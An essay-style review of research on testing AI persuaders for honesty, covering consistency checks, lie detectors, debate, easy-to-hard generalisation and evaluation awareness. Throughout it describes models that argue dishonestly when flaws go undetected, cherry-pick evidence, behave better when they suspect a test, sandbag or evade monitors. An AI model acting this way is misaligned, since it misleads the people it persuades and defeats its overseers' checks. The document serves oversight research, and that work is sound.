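Forecasting systems that search the web for each question still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found this with a GPT-5.1 forecaster and compared ways to reconcile its forecasts. When a language model without special training reconciled them, every measured contradiction disappeared, but the forecasts' Brier score got 4% worse. Training a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each forecast removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency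 and improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

Questions that don't ask for probabilities allow a looser test. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, added irrelevant sentences before a question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to a palace, and measured how much the answers changed. They used *AUROC* to measure how well stability identified correct answers. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Stability scored 0.92 on simple arithmetic but only 0.60 on high-school statistics. It did better than repeating the question, which can produce the same wrong answer every time, and much better than asking the models how confident they were.

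### Why a consistent falsehood passes

All these tests check for inconsistency between a model's answers, which a false belief need not cause. Suppose the model has learned from a flawed but widely cited study that free buses never reduce traffic. It will give that answer to drivers and passengers, however the question is worded, with probabilities that add up correctly. A deceptive model could be just as consistent by sticking to one false answer. Fluri and colleagues suggest that honest answers may be easier to keep consistent than lies, which is plausible for a long cross-examination but much less so for one claim about traffic.

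More elaborate checks make this harder because the model has to keep its falsehood consistent with its other answers. The council could ask how many passengers the free buses will attract, how many of those people drive now, and how many car trips the city has. If the answers imply that traffic will fall by 8%, they contradict a forecast that it will fall by less than 5%. But a model could adjust those answers too, so the tester should include some quantities that someone can measure, such as current passenger counts. The model's answers then have to match the measurements as well as each other.

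### Checking the argument instead of its effect

Fact-checkers can split the bus argument into separate claims and check each one, whether or not the argument convinced anyone. Costello and colleagues did this with 95,707 statements, using an AI model connected to the web.

The standard GPT-4o's main claims were clearly false about five times as often when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them. This suggests that a tester could get some evidence about a question with no known answer by having the persuader argue both sides and checking which side relies on more false claims. The result would only be a clue, partly because a web-connected checker may reflect the views of the pages it finds. The difference is also much smaller when the model is careful. When GPT-4o was instructed to be truthful, its claims for the theories were false only about one and a half times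 as often as its claims against them.

Misleading arguments can also persuade people without many false claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, although only 40.7% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's.

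The tester therefore has to look for what the argument leaves out. In the earlier example of 40 facts about the bus plan, 28 point toward the plan's true outcome. Suppose a researcher draws ten of them at random, instead of letting the persuader choose, and seven point toward success. That result is about 100 times as likely if the plan would work as if it would fail. This evidence depends on how the facts were chosen, so checking each fact more carefully can't replace the random draw.

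Nobody has a complete list of relevant facts, but a researcher can set a rule for which cases to count before reading the argument, such as every city of similar size that has made its buses free since 2000. The researcher then counts how many of these cases the argument mentions and checks which side the missing ones support. This would reveal the two missing cities. Checking the persuader's argument for the other side takes less work, since a model arguing that the plan will work would probably mention them. A dishonest model could weaken that argument on purpose, so it shouldn't be the only source.

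### Scoring the logic

A tester can also check whether an argument's conclusion follows from the reasons given. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared the results of this check with how persuasive the arguments seemed. They used 192 debates about the role of government in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems, built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium.

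The debates followed formal rules that let a debater make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, question a statement, concede or retract. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and the results determined how debaters ranked on logic. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

The nine AI systems took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. The student who ranked 15th for persuasiveness came first on logic, where students took five of the top ten places. The two AI systems that readers had found most persuasive fell to 13th and 14th on logic. Both could look up arguments in a database and had several AI agents working together. These additions seem to have made their arguments more appealing without reliably making them sounder.

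This supports keeping the two scores separate, but the ranking is weaker evidence about logic than it appears. The AI debaters decided for themselves whether they had lost, so a model that concedes politely would rank below a stubborn one with worse arguments. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did no significance tests. The AI systems also fell on logic only in relative terms, since they still ranked above the students, averaging 8th compared with 14th. A tester who copies the design should have an independent referee decide when a claim has failed.

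Sound logic wouldn't settle the bus question either. If traffic fell in none of the cities the model describes, and those cities are typical, it is reasonable to conclude that the plan will probably fail. But the cities aren't typical, and a referee who considers only the debate can't know that.

### Comparing the argument with what the model believes

If the tester could find out what the model believes about the buses, a lie would show up as a difference between its belief and its argument. The simplest way is to ask the model outside the conversation with the judge, but a model that has misled someone may repeat the claim. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes getting more accurate answers by adding a separate role, the *observer*, to an open model with 27 billion parameters. The observer uses the same network as the part that talks to users, but its only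 task is to answer questions about that part accurately, and its answers stay out of the conversation.

The researchers trained the observer on questions about behavior they could check. For example, the observer might have to predict how the model would respond to a request, and the researchers would compare that prediction with the model's actual replies. They then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct absent from its training.

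| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Model given general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Decoder reading the model's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |

Access to the model's own network seems to matter, because two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The training also made the original model easier to question, and asking it directly afterwards scored 0.892. These results come from one fairly small model. When the observer reasoned before answering, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the transcript.

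To score any such detector, researchers need cases in which they know whether the model was misleading someone. For one test, they took 146 science questions, mostly from benchmarks with answer keys, and placed them in a context that made a correct answer seem dangerous. If the model answered differently under that pressure, they counted it as a lie. In another test, the model claimed to have run code when it couldn't run any. The known answer there was about the model's actions rather than a fact about the world, but the researchers still needed it to tell right detections from wrong ones.

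A tester also needs labeled cases to set the alarm threshold. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest arguments. If 50 of 1,000 arguments are lies, it flags 45 lies and 95 honest arguments, so only about a third of its alarms are right. Without labeled cases, the tester wouldn't know either error rate and couldn't interpret an alarm about the buses.

Those error rates may not carry over to the bus question. No record shows what the model believes about the plan, and the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it may already be deceptive. Wen and colleagues' detector, for example, failed on models that had learned, through training, to mislead. The introspective study did not test models with hidden goals, which would have been a closer comparison. Even a perfect detector would not flag a model that is sincerely wrong about the buses.

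The researchers recommend against rewarding or punishing the model based on the observer's reports, because the model could learn to evade the observer. For the same reason, a tester should keep any detector used for a final check out of the persuader's training.

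## Whether results on easier questions hold on harder ones

A lie detector's error rates, like every other measurement, may not carry over to the bus question. The acceptance gaps were all measured on questions that somebody could settle, but nobody can settle the one the council wants advice on. To rely on the tests, the council has to infer that because the model persuaded people honestly when someone could check, it also does so when no one can.

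People regularly judge cases they haven't checked by the ones they have, and often they are right to. An auditor who finds no fraud in 50 of a firm's invoices has good grounds for trusting the rest if she picked the 50 at random and the clerk who wrote them didn't know which ones she would pick. Someone testing an AI persuader usually has neither advantage. The inference from easy questions to hard ones can fail in at least five ways, and in each case the model could still get perfect results on the easy questions.

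### Which questions have answers

Suppose 30 cities have made their buses free, and published studies agree about what happened to car traffic in 10 of them. A tester who needs an answer key will write questions about those 10. The effect there was probably large or the data unusually good, so almost all the evidence points the same way and an honest argument is easy to make. For the other 20 cities, a persuader has much more room to choose which evidence to mention. A model that cherry-picks evidence whenever this works could therefore look honest on the test and still mislead people about those 20.

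AI benchmarks in general have this bias, because they often contain only tasks that are easy to grade (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The research group Epoch AI therefore also gives models tasks from its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

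These grades measure the quality of work rather than honesty, and they come from one organization's tasks. But anyone predicting the comparison from the benchmark index would have expected a tie. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, was careful to say that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks", and a tester could word conclusions about persuasion just as narrowly.

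A tester can partly measure the bias, for example by drawing 200 real user requests at random, trying to settle each one, and comparing the settled questions with the rest. If the persuader's arguments on the unsettled questions are much longer, or leave judges much more confident, results on the settled questions are a poor guide to the unsettled ones.

### When lying starts to pay

Honesty may be a tactic that wins on easy questions but not on hard ones. Suppose an honest argument convinces 70% of judges, while a dishonest one convinces 90% of the judges who miss its flaw and none of those who find it. If half the judges find the flaw on an easy question, the dishonest argument convinces 45% of all judges, but if only a tenth find it on a hard question, the dishonest argument convinces 81%. Dishonesty wins whenever fewer than about 22% of judges find the flaw.

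A model that has learned to win would argue honestly when judges find flaws often enough for honesty to win, and dishonestly when they don't. Its goal would be the same in both cases. If judges find flaws that often on every question with an answer key, testing will reveal no dishonesty, and judge hacking will show up only in use. A model trained where honesty wins could instead pick up a habit of honesty and keep it on harder questions, as developers may hope, but a perfect record on the easier questions would be equally consistent with honesty used only as a way to win.

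The tester can at least measure the detection rate by planting errors in arguments of increasing difficulty and recording how often judges find them. When the rate nears the break-even point, the tester can reasonably expect trouble even from a model that has behaved perfectly so far.

### Telling the truth and telling people what they would accept

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a problem that remains even if the training never rewards a false answer. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owner watches through a camera. She trains the AI to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using only cases where she is sure of the answer. The AI could learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what she would conclude from the camera. Both rules give the right answer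 in every training case, but they give different answers when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but under the second rule it will answer that the diamond is still there.

Testing a persuader on more easy questions doesn't show whether it will be honest on harder ones. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the persuader has learned to argue for whatever its judges would accept. On questions the judges can answer for themselves, that rule and honesty both lead to the right answer. Each right answer is therefore equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the tester's estimate should still be 30% after 10,000 of them.

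Questions that the judges get wrong and the tester can settle separate the two rules, which is probably the best reason to write them. But they don't separate the truth from what the people who wrote the answer key would accept. A model that predicts what experts would mark as correct will do very well on physics questions, but if transport economists share a mistake about free buses, it will argue for that mistake. The tester can therefore show that the model doesn't merely tell lawyers what lawyers would accept, but it is much harder to show that it doesn't merely tell economists what economists would accept. Machine-checked proofs are an exception, because whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

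### Flaws that nobody can locate

An argument can be so long that even a second AI can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called such arguments *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater supports a false claim with many plausible steps, at least one of which must be wrong. The opponent may be certain that the claim is false but unable to identify the wrong step.

A computer can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose an AI argues that such a number is prime and supports this with 1,000 claims, each that a particular range contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which, and that can be vastly harder than showing the number is not prime. If it guesses, it will almost always attack a true claim. In contrast,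 when two AIs argued about how many primes there are below a million, the opponent could count the primes in each half, so it always knew which claim to challenge.

The judge can't reject every argument that the opponent says has a hidden flaw, because the opponent could then defeat any long argument, including true ones. In the bus example, one AI's forecast might depend on 1,000 assumptions about households. A second AI might reach the opposite forecast from its own assumptions, and neither AI could tell which assumptions cause the disagreement. This problem seldom comes up on easy questions because the arguments are short.

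*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around the problem. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example with factors, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't pick a claim for which that estimate is badly wrong.

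The method requires arguments to be *stable* so that the false conclusion doesn't win anyway. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps would not overturn its conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be true is not stable. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. An argument based on 20 comparable cities is more stable, because the studies of two or three could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when arguments are stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

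The proof doesn't establish that true answers to hard questions have stable arguments, and I doubt that all of them do. The case for the bus plan might depend on how commuters respond to one ring road, and then a small error about the road would change the conclusion. The method also relies on people judging the smallest claims correctly, and on training that finds the strategies in the proof.

### When the model recognizes the test

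A model may know when someone is testing it, unlike the clerk, who didn't know which invoices the auditor would check. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, the model would raise the possibility in all but about 20 of 500 conversations in a persuasion test, and it might have suspected a test in those 20 without writing so.

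A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if the model behaves as it would have anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that developers publish much more about how often models suspect a test than about how the suspicion affects their behavior. Anthropic's reviewers connected internal signs of test awareness in Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but cheema found little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

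The direct evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described effects in the same direction, with models misbehaving covertly more often once researchers had suppressed their awareness of the test.

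OpenAI's results point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

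A persuader could also easily misread the purpose of a test. It may argue for a falsehood as hard as it can if it thinks the tester is measuring persuasive skill, but it may refuse, or argue badly on purpose, if it thinks the test is about honesty. A tester can check for this with little effort by asking the persuader the same questions with the true purpose, a false purpose or no purpose stated, and comparing the acceptance gaps. If the gaps differ widely, the one measured in the test may not match the one users will get.

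Making the test more like real use also helps. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. Because these conversations reflect what users actually ask, they also reduce the bias toward gradable questions, but most have no answer key. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even a good measure of whether a model recognizes tests would need data from real use to validate it, so the problem is hard to avoid entirely. For persuasion, a developer can collect some of that data fairly safely, because users ask for forecasts every day and many of those forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

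### Does skill carry over from easy to hard?

The most encouraging evidence comes from mathematics. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on competition problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5. They then used it to choose among other models' solutions at all five levels. With majority voting over 256 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model that had also trained only on easy problems solved 46.0% of a 500-problem test. With an evaluator and 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 52.5%. The evaluators helped especially on levels 4 and 5, so what they had learned from easy problems evidently still applied to harder ones.

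Current models solve these problems easily, and the difference in difficulty between level 3 and level 5 is small compared with the difference between an exam question and the bus plan. Levels 1 to 3 also make up about 45% of the dataset, so the overall scores partly measure performance on easy problems. For the most part, nobody was trying to make the evaluator accept a convincing wrong solution. Sun and colleagues did train a smaller model to earn the evaluator's approval, which is a mild form of this. It reached 34.0%, and they found that such training could work better than training on the answers to problems of every level.

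Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of models had done on them. Neither training on easy questions nor on hard ones consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty. They trained models to answer questions rather than to evaluate answers, so their finding doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it makes it risky to assume that skill on easier questions carries over to harder ones.

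Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the capability gap more directly. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and gave each player a chess-style rating, under which a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%. They then estimated how ratings in four games depend on a model's general capability. At a gap of 400 points in general capability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of successful oversight in debate and a 9.4% to 13.5% chance in the other three games, with lower chances for stronger models. These figures already assume a well-planned chain of models, each overseeing the next.

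Debate held up much better than the alternatives, which is encouraging. But ratings stay flat over some ranges of capability and change over another, so an overseer's results can look stable across a range of models and then start to fall. The players were also all AI models in games with a known winner, and the numbers depend on the fitted curves.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A tester who measures judges on questions where they still outperform the persuader could therefore misjudge how much they contribute on harder questions, and even whether they help or hurt.

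### Persuasion in studies and in elections

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) is one attempt to compare the results of persuasion studies with events outside them. It argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertising before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Only 1.7% of voters replied when one campaign sent them text messages from a chatbot. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT mostly failed to reach anyone.

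The election result is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertising. Most of the money also went on advertisements, whereas the studies that worry people involved conversations. The text messages are more comparable to those studies. Out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 replied, and 10% to 20% of those, or 170 to 340 people, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had persuaded all of them, the campaign would have changed very few votes.

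These figures show that the chatbot couldn't get people's attention, but they show little about its effect on people who did pay attention. Tadepalli gives a similar explanation, that people in studies have agreed to take part in a long conversation, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. There is also some evidence that the effect extends beyond self-reported opinions. In the final study of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the project that tested the championship debaters, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But those participants had already agreed to talk, so this doesn't refute Tadepalli.

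Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion, qualified with "probably", and adds that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current models are. That seems about right for mass persuasion. The council's position is different because its three readers have agreed to read the report carefully and have some reason to trust its source. Their conditions are very close to those Tadepalli considers unrealistically easy for an AI.

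### Grading questions by difficulty

A tester can't measure the acceptance gap on a question without an answer, but can find out how well easier questions predict harder ones among those that have answers. Recchia and colleagues urge researchers to test whether oversight methods hold up as problems get harder and models more capable. For persuasion, the procedure could be:

1. A separate group of judges answers every question without the persuader and looks for planted errors. The tester uses their results to sort the questions into four levels of difficulty.
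2. The tester puts the hardest level aside.
3. New judges hear the persuader argue for true and false claims at the three easier levels, and the tester calculates the acceptance gap at each.
4. The tester writes down a predicted gap for the hardest level, a margin of error, and the result that would count as a failure.
5. Only then do judges see the hardest level.

The tester must not sort the questions by how often the persuader succeeded, because that sorting alone would make the gap shrink from level to level. The tester should also write down the prediction before seeing the result, because afterward almost any result looks like a continuation of the trend.

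Suppose the gaps at the three easier levels are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. A straight line through them predicts 0.15 at the fourth. Suppose also that judges have a gap of 0.75 on questions where they can follow the argument far enough to find a flaw, and no gap on the rest. The three results would then mean that judges can do this on 80%, 60% and 40% of the questions. The gap at the fourth level will be 0.15 if that share falls to 20%, but zero if the arguments there are all too long for anyone to follow.

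| Level | Share of questions where judges can find a flaw | Gap with a steady decline | Gap with a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 (held back) | 20% or none | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The first three rows give no reason to prefer either column. With 100 true and 100 false claims per level, the straight line's prediction has a margin of error of about 0.19, so a gap of zero wouldn't count against it. Using 1,000 of each would cut the margin to about 0.06, but the tester would still be assuming that the line stays straight, and can check that only by testing at the fourth level. To have an 80% chance of telling a gap of 0.15 from zero, the tester needs about 170 true and 170 false claims at that level, all judged independently.

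In this example, the council may not need to wait for the answer. If judges accept 65% of true claims and 50% of false ones, a gap of 0.15, then a claim with a 50% chance of being true has only about a 57% chance once they accept it. If the gap shrinks by the same amount at each level, it reaches zero at the next one.

On harder questions, judges are worse at finding flaws and the persuader is more likely to be mistaken. To separate these effects, the tester can keep the questions fixed and weaken the judges, by giving them five minutes instead of thirty, taking away their search engine, or using a smaller model as the judge. If the gap on level 1 questions falls from 0.60 to 0.30 when judges have less time, the gap depends largely on their ability to check, and the tester should expect that ability to matter on harder questions too. If the gap hardly changes when judges are weakened but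 shrinks on harder questions, the tester should look at the persuader's errors and at the questions themselves.

Weakening the judges in several small steps can also show whether the gap declines gradually or suddenly. A sudden drop is a strong reason not to extrapolate in a straight line, while a gradual decline is only mildly reassuring because weakening judges doesn't fully reproduce a wide difference in capability.

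A successful prediction supports extrapolating one difficulty level further, and several in a row support going somewhat beyond that. Successful predictions don't address the possibility that the persuader recognizes the test, and they do little about the bias toward questions with known answers, because the fourth level also has an answer key.

### A safety case that depends on debate

No set of test results can cover the hardest questions by itself, so developers may try to support their results with an argument about how they trained the model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper is for an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer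 uses debate to train the AI to be honest, and continues the training while the AI is in use.

The case rests on four claims: that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

All four claims need more support than anyone has so far provided. The first needs some guarantee that the model explored its options in training, because a model that deliberately avoided trying its best arguments could appear to have mastered debate when it hadn't. The second needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, such as prover-estimator debate, which assumes stability. It also needs human judges whose errors a debater can't exploit. To support the third by continued training, the developer has to keep paying people to judge debates on the questions that come up in use, which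 will include the hardest ones. Buhl and colleagues present these as open research problems.

The fourth claim is easiest to defend for a research assistant, which gives thousands of small answers. If a few are wrong, later experiments will probably expose them. But the council votes only once, and if a false argument leads it to drop the plan, no later experiment will correct the mistake. The council could make the claim more plausible by changing the decision, for example by making buses free on a few routes for six months and counting the cars.
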